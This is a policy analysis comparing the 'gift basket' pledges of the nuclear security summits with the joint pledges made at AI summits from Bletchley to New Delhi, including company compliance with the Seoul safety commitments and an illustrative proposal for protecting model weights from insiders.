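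Some groups work both inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971, meets outside the NPT but works out which exports the treaty's rules cover. It regularly reports to the treaty's members and sends updates of its export list to the IAEA. A group of states frustrated with the NPT took their campaign for disarmament outside it, which led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

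Dee does not classify gift baskets, but they began as groups outside the IAEA, since their members met at an invitation-only summit and did not need the agency's approval. Eleven of the baskets later moved partly inside the agency when they became IAEA information circulars.

In Dee's account, outside groups struggle to win over countries that had no part in their decisions. She recommends that small groups include countries from different regions, tell others what they are doing and bring their work regularly into the larger institution. Many baskets did fairly well on the first two recommendations. Jordan and Indonesia led some of them, whereas states with nuclear weapons started all the outside groups Dee examines, and the baskets' texts were public. Even so, very few countries from outside the summits joined.

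The signatories of most baskets did little to bring their work into the IAEA beyond sending the agency a text once, while the Zangger Committee has kept returning to NPT meetings for decades. The insider threat group comes closest to the committee's practice, and its basket has also gained the most new signatories.

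## Joint pledges by some participants at the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence (AI): at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. At each, some participants made pledges that the others did not. The table shows the three main joint pledges from Bletchley and Seoul.

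| Pledge | Who joined | Main undertaking | Deadline | Reporting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, 2023 | 10 states, the EU and 10 companies | Test advanced models before and after release | None | None | A British testing institute, but slow access to models |
| AI safety science, 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Cooperate on research and build a network | None | No set form | A network of ten institutes and offices |
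| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The Paris summit | Public updates by each company | 12 frameworks |

### Bletchley: testing new models

China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the main text of the first summit. On the second day, a smaller group without China discussed safety testing. It consisted of the Group of Seven (G7) countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The ten include both Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind.

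Their subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in outside testing of these models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety.

The governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and to pass results to countries where a model would be used. Most of these plans had qualifications. For example, governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They set no deadline and did not promise to report.

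The firmest contribution was the AI Safety Institute that the United Kingdom had launched. The institute's first task was to have its tests ready for the models due out in 2024. At a nuclear summit, this contribution would have been called a house gift because it came from a single country.

The statement made developers responsible for testing their own models, but it did not include a promise to let a government institute test them before release. Four developers had reportedly agreed at the summit to allow such testing, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access. Because the promise was not in the published statement, outsiders could not check exactly what the companies had agreed to or when they were supposed to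 do it.

The Bletchley statement resembled a gift basket, but it was a chair's statement, the host's record of what a meeting agreed, so other governments had no text to sign later. The group hoped to cooperate with more countries, but on testing it meant governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which is narrower than the open invitation that came with many gift baskets.

### Seoul: a network of safety institutes

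The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the second summit together. On 21 May 2024, leaders of the same ten states and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration with a more specific annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed a separate statement. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they wanted to develop shared risk thresholds and identify when a model's abilities could pose severe risks, such as helping someone acquire chemical weapons. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

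The leaders' annex was loosely worded. The leaders expressed a "shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding of AI safety, which "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They intended to report progress but did not say how, when or to whom. In the last paragraph, they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

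Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records the network's launch six months later, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, by institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the leaders' annex, while Germany and Italy had signed it but had no institute or office of their own among the founders.

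This was a concrete result from a vague text, like the working group that grew out of the gift basket on insider threats. In both cases, specialist organisations with their own staff did the work after the summits. The annex probably deserves only part of the credit, because its signatories were already commending one another for creating such institutes, but it did give the institutes a mandate from the signatories' leaders to work together.

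The network also had a narrower membership than the summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written before the Paris meeting, warned that relying heavily on the network might make countries such as China feel excluded and discourage them from taking part in the summits.

### Seoul: the company commitments

On the day that the leaders issued their declaration, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the companies were American, and the others included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight undertakings:

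1. Assess the risks of frontier models, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and monitor how close a model comes.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
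4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do these things.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources within the company.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out the first six undertakings, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
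8. Explain how governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, if they do.

Each company would show how it had done this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. If it later changed its approach, it would explain why in a public update. The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, including investing in safeguards against insiders who might steal model weights.

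This pledge was the most like a well-designed gift basket of any made at the AI summits, because it had a definite product, a date about nine months away and a promise of public information. The fourth undertaking could also be costly to keep, since a company might have to give up a product it had spent a great deal to build.

Its weakness was that each company set its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company had to approve them. Companies were supposed to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and it was supposed to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. The 2014 pledge on radioactive sources had a similar weakness.

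### Which companies published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies joined after the Seoul summit, which brings the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows an update to the list of companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also keeps a public list of the frameworks. The list includes a link to each one and the names of the companies that have not published any, but it does not rate the quality of the policies. The table is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

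| Status in March 2025 | Original 16 companies | Four that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on devices such as phones.

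Three of the 12 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the organisers drew on them for the commitments, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. For these three, the pledge mostly meant continuing work they had already started.

The dates of the other frameworks suggest that the deadline had some effect. More than half of the 12 came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Since all 12 were on METR's list by March, at least seven companies must have published theirs in the first three months of the year. Meta published its framework just before the Paris summit. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, because their rivals had one or because they expected regulation. The frameworks are still better evidence of influence than most gift baskets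 left, because most of these companies had no framework when they agreed to write one.

A stricter assessment by the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found worse results. It graded the original 16 companies on their policies and, where it had evidence, on how they had put them into practice. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil at least one part of the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

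This is compatible with METR's count. Six of the original companies had not published a full framework by March, and they are probably the six with an F. If so, the other four that fell short, including Meta and xAI, had frameworks that left something out. The grades depend on the group's opinion of what a good policy contains, while it is much easier to establish whether a framework exists.

The number of frameworks seems to have stopped growing after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) reported that eight of the 20 companies had still not honoured the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) also found 12 developers with a framework. These later counts may rely partly on METR's list, so they could have missed a new framework from a smaller company.

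Some of the companies that did not publish may have thought they had nothing to report, since the commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and not every company on the list builds such models. But the text has no exemption from publishing for those companies, and a short public explanation would have made their reason clear.

The frameworks also vary in how much they promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many elements missing or underspecified, and commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had complied.

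Meta and Google both added conditions that don't appear in the Seoul commitments. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google's condition has a rationale, since one careful company can't protect the public if its competitors release equally dangerous models without safeguards, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

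### How the frameworks changed

A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and the Seoul text allowed this as long as the company was open about the change and gave its reasons. The best evidence on how companies used this freedom is Zhu's study, which traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies, all original signatories.

Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it into another document. But companies also added 173 new commitments to the frameworks.

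For eight of the revisions, the company published a changelog or announcement explaining the changes. These accounts omitted 30% of the significant changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. If both groups count as unannounced, companies failed to announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

AI models did much of the coding for the study, and nobody other than Zhu checked it independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the exact percentages for announcements are uncertain. They agreed much more closely about whether a commitment had become weaker.

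Among other changes, Google DeepMind revised its threshold for when AI would be speeding up AI research dangerously fast. The company had defined this as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, but the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" in the announcement. The revision made the threshold harder to check, although the Seoul text had called for thresholds that someone could check.

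Anthropic's largest revision, in February 2026, made 86 significant changes. The company explained at length why it was loosening promises it had made regardless of what its competitors did, but it did not point out many of the individual changes. This arguably satisfied the Seoul commitments, in which companies pledged to be open and give reasons but not to list every change. xAI has a weaker case because it revised its framework four times, making 88 significant changes, and published no explanation for any of them.

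Some gift baskets also became weaker over time, but a group of governments negotiated each new text, and a state that disliked it could stay out. Each AI company revises its own promises without needing the other companies' agreement.

### Paris: a declaration without two of the leading states

The company frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which was larger than the first summit and had a wider agenda. The first had concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, whereas France organised separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture.

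The main Paris statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, mentions participants from more than 100 countries (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Fifty-eight countries signed it (South Asia Times, 2025), including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom. Both of those countries had joined every main text agreed by states at the first two summits, and most of the companies that made the Seoul commitments are based in the United States.

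Unlike the nuclear communiqués, the main statement in Paris was optional, so no single state could block it. France could publish the text even though two leading AI powers rejected it, but without their support it was a less useful guide to what governments would do about the most advanced models.

Smaller groups also formed in Paris, including a group of states that signed a charter on AI in the public interest. The signatories backed a new global initiative and promised to work out what each could contribute in chosen areas. The charter resembles a gift basket in form and, like many gift baskets, let each signatory decide how much to do.

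### New Delhi: many endorsements and a list of voluntary schemes

Nolan (2026) points out in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. The declaration text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed this one, as did China, Russia and Iran.

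The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as additions over the next three days. Gift baskets gained late signatories much more slowly.

The declaration drew such wide support because it required very little of its endorsers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of examples of useful AI applications, a network of scientific institutions, and guidelines on retraining workers. They "recognize" a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI and a set of principles on energy efficiency. The text does not commit endorsers to take part in any of these schemes and sets no dates.

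The declaration therefore let India present a range of projects to everyone and let countries choose later which ones to join. Unlike a gift basket's list of signatories, the declaration's list of endorsers does not show which countries have accepted which task.

One short section covers the security of AI, and in it the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They do not name the Seoul commitments or the network of safety institutes, even though all ten of the network's founders, or their governments, endorsed the text.

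Companies made a separate pledge in New Delhi, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, a review by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of the companies. Seven were large foreign developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and four were Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They promised to improve measurement of AI use in the economy and evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures.

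India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first of these would involve "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. He adds in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) that the information should help governments make policy on matters such as jobs. All seven foreign companies had also made the Seoul commitments, but the new pledge did not build on them. It covered different subjects and would never require a company to hold back a model.

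This change of direction comes partly from how governments organise the series. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote that hosts were chosen ad hoc and that each was free to shape the meeting around its own priorities. They proposed choosing hosts two years ahead, keeping a small permanent team and holding meetings between summits to track earlier commitments. Without such arrangements, the next host has no particular duty to check what became of earlier pledges.

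### When companies sign instead of states

The gift basket on medical isotopes depended on private producers that had not signed it. The Seoul commitments did not have this problem, because the companies that signed them control their own models and could do what they promised without waiting for a parliament or another firm.

The companies were also largely unsupervised. Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, but the text did not make either government responsible for checking compliance. By contrast, when the United Kingdom led the gift basket on information security, it surveyed the signatories and published their answers. METR and The Midas Project publicly tallied compliance with the Seoul commitments. They could compare companies' documents, but a company can withhold details to protect commercial secrets, just as states withheld details of how they guarded nuclear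 sites. Under the text, companies should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Competition makes company pledges harder to keep than most pledges on nuclear security. A company that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. It rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six measures and strained on the other two. Companies also had an uneven record on an earlier set of promises. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best on labelling AI-made content and worst on securing model weights.

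Governments, however, can turn a company's promise into law, which no one could do to the states in a gift basket. This has begun to happen with the safety frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and to publicly justify any material change to it within 30 days. The law applies whether or not they made commitments in Seoul. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also keep a framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Velasco and colleagues write that the European code built on the summit commitments.

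## Would gift baskets suit AI summits?

Nobody appears to have proposed gift baskets for AI summits by that name. Amandeep Singh Gill would have been an obvious person to do so, since he was India's sherpa for the nuclear summits, wrote a history of them and later became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process* (Sethi, 2020) reviews Gill's history. Gill credits house gifts and gift baskets with making governments learn faster, because each expected to have to bring something to the next summit. Sethi thinks other multilateral forums could learn from this, but suggests using the format to reduce the risk of nuclear war, while Davenport suggests using it for disarmament.

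Writers who draw nuclear lessons for AI tend to choose other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw such lessons, on subjects from international security to domestic safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, points to a 1955 Geneva conference where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian uses of nuclear energy.

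AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects comparisons between nuclear and AI governance, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the analogy inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models. This objection matters less for gift baskets because they are a way of negotiating that could apply to almost any subject. The case for using them at AI summits rests on published complaints about those summits and on inferences from the nuclear record.

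### What baskets could fix

The complaints are mostly about weak common texts. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times, published during the summit, that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. In the end, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. A text that satisfied one of these governments might well have put off the other.

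With gift baskets, Britain could have drafted its own text on national security and offered it to whoever agreed. This remedy is an inference, but the view that large AI summits are a poor place to negotiate has been published. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the New Delhi summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". When the summit ended, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told reporters that its commitments were "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn. Philippe Metzger, who heads an international standards body, says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world.

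Willing states could also move first. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) includes this idea without calling it a gift basket. The paper summarises a 42-person roundtable and 55 written submissions about the next summit. Contributors separated subjects where "coalitions of the willing can move ahead" from those that need the major powers. They also asked for a few practical products and a way to follow up on them. The contributors were volunteers, many from Swiss organisations, so their views may not match those of the governments that would have to sign.

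Those governments will meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026). The office is encouraging preparatory events, where a lead state could introduce a draft and look for partners, much as the nuclear sherpas did.

Another possible advantage is that a gift basket can be left open for any government to sign later. The United States invited more countries to the nuclear summits partly to head off criticism from those left out, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Leaving a text open is easier than inviting more countries, though few countries from outside those summits signed.

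These hopes should be modest, because AI lacks some of the settled methods that nuclear security had. Holgate writes that experts already knew how to improve nuclear security, but governments lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions. A president's signature could help with that. In AI, researchers still disagree about how to test whether an advanced model is safe, and political will cannot supply the missing method. Baskets would therefore suit subjects where good practice is fairly settled, such as security against theft, or projects to develop the missing methods.

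### Did health and climate diplomacy copy the format?

In a 2016 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Naomi Egel traces both the "action packages" of the Global Health Security Agenda and the "Intended Nationally Determined Contributions" of the UN climate process to gift baskets.

The health comparison is reasonably sound. In an action package, a group of countries works together on a single subject, such as laboratories or immunisation. Egel gives no evidence of who took the idea from whom, so the comparison shows that a similar format can work in another field, but not necessarily that it spread from the nuclear summits.

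The climate comparison is much weaker. Egel defines gift baskets as initiatives from "different groupings of countries", but each government wrote its own climate contribution, which makes these contributions closer to house gifts. Governments had also put forward voluntary national targets after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, more than two years before the first gift baskets, so the nuclear summits can't have been the source of that approach.

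The climate record is a warning, however. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that negotiators took 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and that its central promises on emissions are non-binding and were too weak even when governments made them. Letting each government choose its own contribution helped produce an agreement, but the contributions were too small in total.

### Two tracks and smaller meetings

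The published proposals closest to gift baskets would change who attends a meeting. Velasco and colleagues suggest dividing AI summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI and might consist of 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union. Leading AI companies would join the discussions, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover the uses of AI in the public interest.

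Membership of Track 1 would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capabilities and whether leading developers fall under its jurisdiction. A gift basket has no such criteria, and its members can differ from one subject to the next. Track 1 could also use gift baskets itself. If it had to agree on everything, 16 members could still weaken a text until the least willing accepted it. Gift baskets would let some members issue their own statements, and the others would only have to not object.

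Velasco and colleagues draw on bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the climate conferences, but their proposals for interim meetings and a small permanent team would also address the weak follow-up on many nuclear baskets.

Chatham House would move more of the work out of the summits. It expects solutions to come from small expert or regional meetings, such as conferences of AI safety scientists, and would use large gatherings to spread what works. It suggests Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as champions. A gift basket could connect the two stages if specialists developed a method in a small group and interested governments adopted it at the next summit. The Dutch basket on nuclear forensics worked roughly like this, because a national institute had already built the tools that the signatories presented.

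### The United States and China

A basket that neither the United States nor China signs might have little effect on the most advanced AI. Chatham House calls many international efforts "a non-starter" without the two countries. Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, expects them to govern the technology themselves, unaffected by anyone else. He thinks summits are useful mainly for sharing information and helping other countries plan.

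*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Both countries are also collecting signatures for their own projects. By summer 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries had signed China's agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments are evidently willing to join voluntary groups, but these groups form around a great power, and gift baskets could too.

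Whether gift baskets would suit AI summits depends on the subject. Countries can agree on a format for reporting AI accidents, or test models in more languages, without the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that linking such efforts can strengthen other countries' collective position, though it can't counter American and Chinese dominance. Reluctant powers may also join later, as China and India did with the pledge on IAEA guidance.

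The United States might consider a text on security. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in his RUSI article, also thinks American support would be easier to win for a narrow focus on the most advanced models. But these replies don't help with a promise to limit what those models can do, because such a promise needs both countries' signatures and a basket can't compel them to sign.

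### Companies and competition

Private companies, not the governments at a summit, directly control the most advanced models. A state that signs a pledge about these models may be promising work that somebody else has to do, as the European governments did with medical isotopes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the AI summits as a key source of voluntary commitments, so companies are used to being asked. However, some companies agreed to a deadline in the Seoul commitments and then missed it.

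Companies and governments could sign the same basket but take on different duties. INTERPOL signed several nuclear baskets, so a signatory need not be a state. Belfield points out that rules for frontier AI would have to cover only five to ten of the biggest companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. A short list of signatories could therefore cover much of the industry, but it would have a large gap if one major company didn't sign.

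Competition is a more serious problem, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers, whereas a country loses little by guarding its uranium. Perlo describes a similar problem with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which required nothing of China. American politicians feared that cutting emissions would damage their economy while China burned cheap coal, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

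Lead states could choose subjects where a signatory gains even if others don't act. A developer already wants to protect its models from theft, and a bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that can prove it does so. More demanding promises could take effect only after named competitors had signed. Google has already made some of its safety measures conditional on what other companies do, but its rivals can't be sure when that condition applies. A joint text could set the same condition and starting date for everyone. But each company could still refuse to sign first, and the nuclear baskets offer no obvious precedent for such a condition.

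### Speed and clutter

The next AI summit will open 16 months after the last one. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about five- to 16-fold from one summit to the next. METR's November 2026 estimate was faster, at about 3.6 months per doubling. A pledge that names a particular capability could be out of date before its deadline.

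The nuclear summits were held only every two years, which was often enough because fences and reactors change slowly. AI changes faster, so the signatories of an AI basket could promise a procedure, such as an annual test against current methods of attack, and let specialists update the details between summits. Velasco and colleagues want interim meetings partly for this reason, though they warn that summits every six months could become repetitive and strain the officials who prepare them. Frequent technical meetings would help keep a basket current but would do little if the signatories had promised the wrong thing.

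Many easy pledges could also make governments appear to be doing more than they are. Egel asked in 2016 whether the format mainly helps countries pick "low-hanging fruit". Holgate counts 935 national commitments and institutional achievements from the nuclear summits, many of them irreversible, but reports that the world's holdings of nuclear material are still growing, which a count of completed pledges would not show.

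A public list of commitments would make empty ones easier to spot. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 where more than 65 participants discussed how the Geneva summit could do this. They wanted each promise to have a named owner and a date, with a review between summits and some independent monitoring. One suggestion was to mark progress with traffic-light colours, as in a UN procedure for reviewing human rights.

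Companies will sometimes fill in reports. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries have reported under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. But the HEU basket showed that a good reporting form can go unused. A list would help only if somebody were responsible for chasing missing entries, and if the host accepted a few demanding baskets rather than dozens of easy ones.

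### Pacing AI development as a hard test

In 2026, people in the AI industry called for a promise that would require them to give something up. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed that call.

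Amodei proposed US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A gift basket would be a poor way to impose that wait. On METR's figures, 90 days is most of the time it takes for the length of task AI agents can handle to double, so a company that waited alone could lose much of its lead. The United States would have to join the promise, and eventually so would China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Outsiders would also have to find out when a model had started helping to build its successor, which happens inside a company's own systems.

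Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A court may reject these claims, but a signed joint promise to delay products would give such plaintiffs stronger evidence than public statements.

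Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit affects some kinds of gift basket more than others. The Seoul commitments are probably hard to portray as a deal to restrict supply, because each company set its own safety thresholds. Governments could avoid much of the problem by signing the basket themselves and then imposing the same rule on every developer by law. They could also promise to publish guidance on which safety information competitors may share. A competition authority could publish this without waiting for other countries.

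The employees' request for tools fits the gift basket format much better than a slowdown. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. A few governments and companies could build and test such a system together without holding back any model. If it worked, a later promise to slow down would be easier to check, though governments would still have to be willing to make that promise.

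### An example: protecting model weights from insiders

Theft of a model's weights is a more promising subject. A thief who copies the weights gets the results of years of research. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* lists such theft among the risks that no G7 country can manage alone. The insiders here would be employees and contractors with access to the weights.

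Belfield has suggested that governments use the summits to agree on security levels for AI. He refers to a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3, though some may have since. The basket in the table is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

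| Element | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Lead states | United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Signatories | Governments with a frontier developer, or a data centre that stores its weights, on their territory, and the developers themselves |
| Governments' promise | Name a qualified assessor by 31 December 2027 |
| Companies' promise | Require two people to approve any copying of weights, and let the assessor test the defences every year |
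| Deliverable | A shared test based on SL3 by 31 December 2027, and a first test at every company by 30 June 2028 |
| Reporting | A public table, updated every six months |
| Later entry | A letter to the lead states, with a first test within a year |

Britain, which has a government institute for AI security, could reuse the approach of its nuclear survey on information security. Singapore could help recruit more widely, since Ó hÉigeartaigh credits it with connecting Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity. The United States would be the most valuable early signatory because most of the leading AI developers are there.

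The test would be a controlled attempt at theft. A trusted person with ordinary staff access would try to move a dummy file the size of the real weights out of the company's systems. The assessor would record whether anyone noticed and how quickly. The result would be easier to judge than a promise to have a "strong security culture", and the test would cost much less than delaying a product.

With the fixed dates, the deadline would not depend on when the next summit takes place. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have expressed interest in hosting a later summit, according to the Global Network Initiative, but a new host might choose other priorities.

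The public table needs a row for every company, including those with nothing to report. In July 2028 it might look like this:

| Developer | Government | Assessor named | Latest test | Serious fault open for over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | State X | October 2027 | May 2028 | No |
| Company B | State X | October 2027 | None, overdue | Not known |
| Company C | State Y | None, overdue | None, overdue | Not known |

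Readers could see that Company B had missed its test and that Company C's government had never appointed anyone to run one. The test findings would stay confidential, as they do after a peer review of a nuclear site.

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to circulate the text. The lead states could publish it on a permanent website and send it to the UN Secretary-General for distribution to the 193 member states. They could also present a draft at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Countries outside the core group could then comment before the wording was final, which the nuclear summits rarely allowed.

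### Where the example could fail

The companies might already be protecting their model weights. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that those that signed the Seoul commitments pledged to do so. They also have a commercial reason to keep that promise. If every signatory passed the first test easily, the basket would have confirmed that the weights were protected without making them much safer. A better measure of its effect would be the number of serious faults the assessors found and the companies then fixed.

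Some developers, including several Chinese ones, also publish their weights for anyone to download. They need to protect those weights from insiders only before release, so they have less reason to join. If one of them released a model as capable as those the signatories were guarding, much of the benefit would disappear.

The signatories might not trust each other either. Governments at the nuclear summits were mainly worried about terrorists, whom none of them wanted to help. With AI, the people most interested in stolen model weights could include a signatory's own intelligence service. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that rival powers still share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Rival governments could therefore exchange test methods, but an American company would hardly let a Chinese assessor study its defences, or a Chinese company an American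 one. Each government would have to choose its own assessors, and the others would have to take the results largely on trust.

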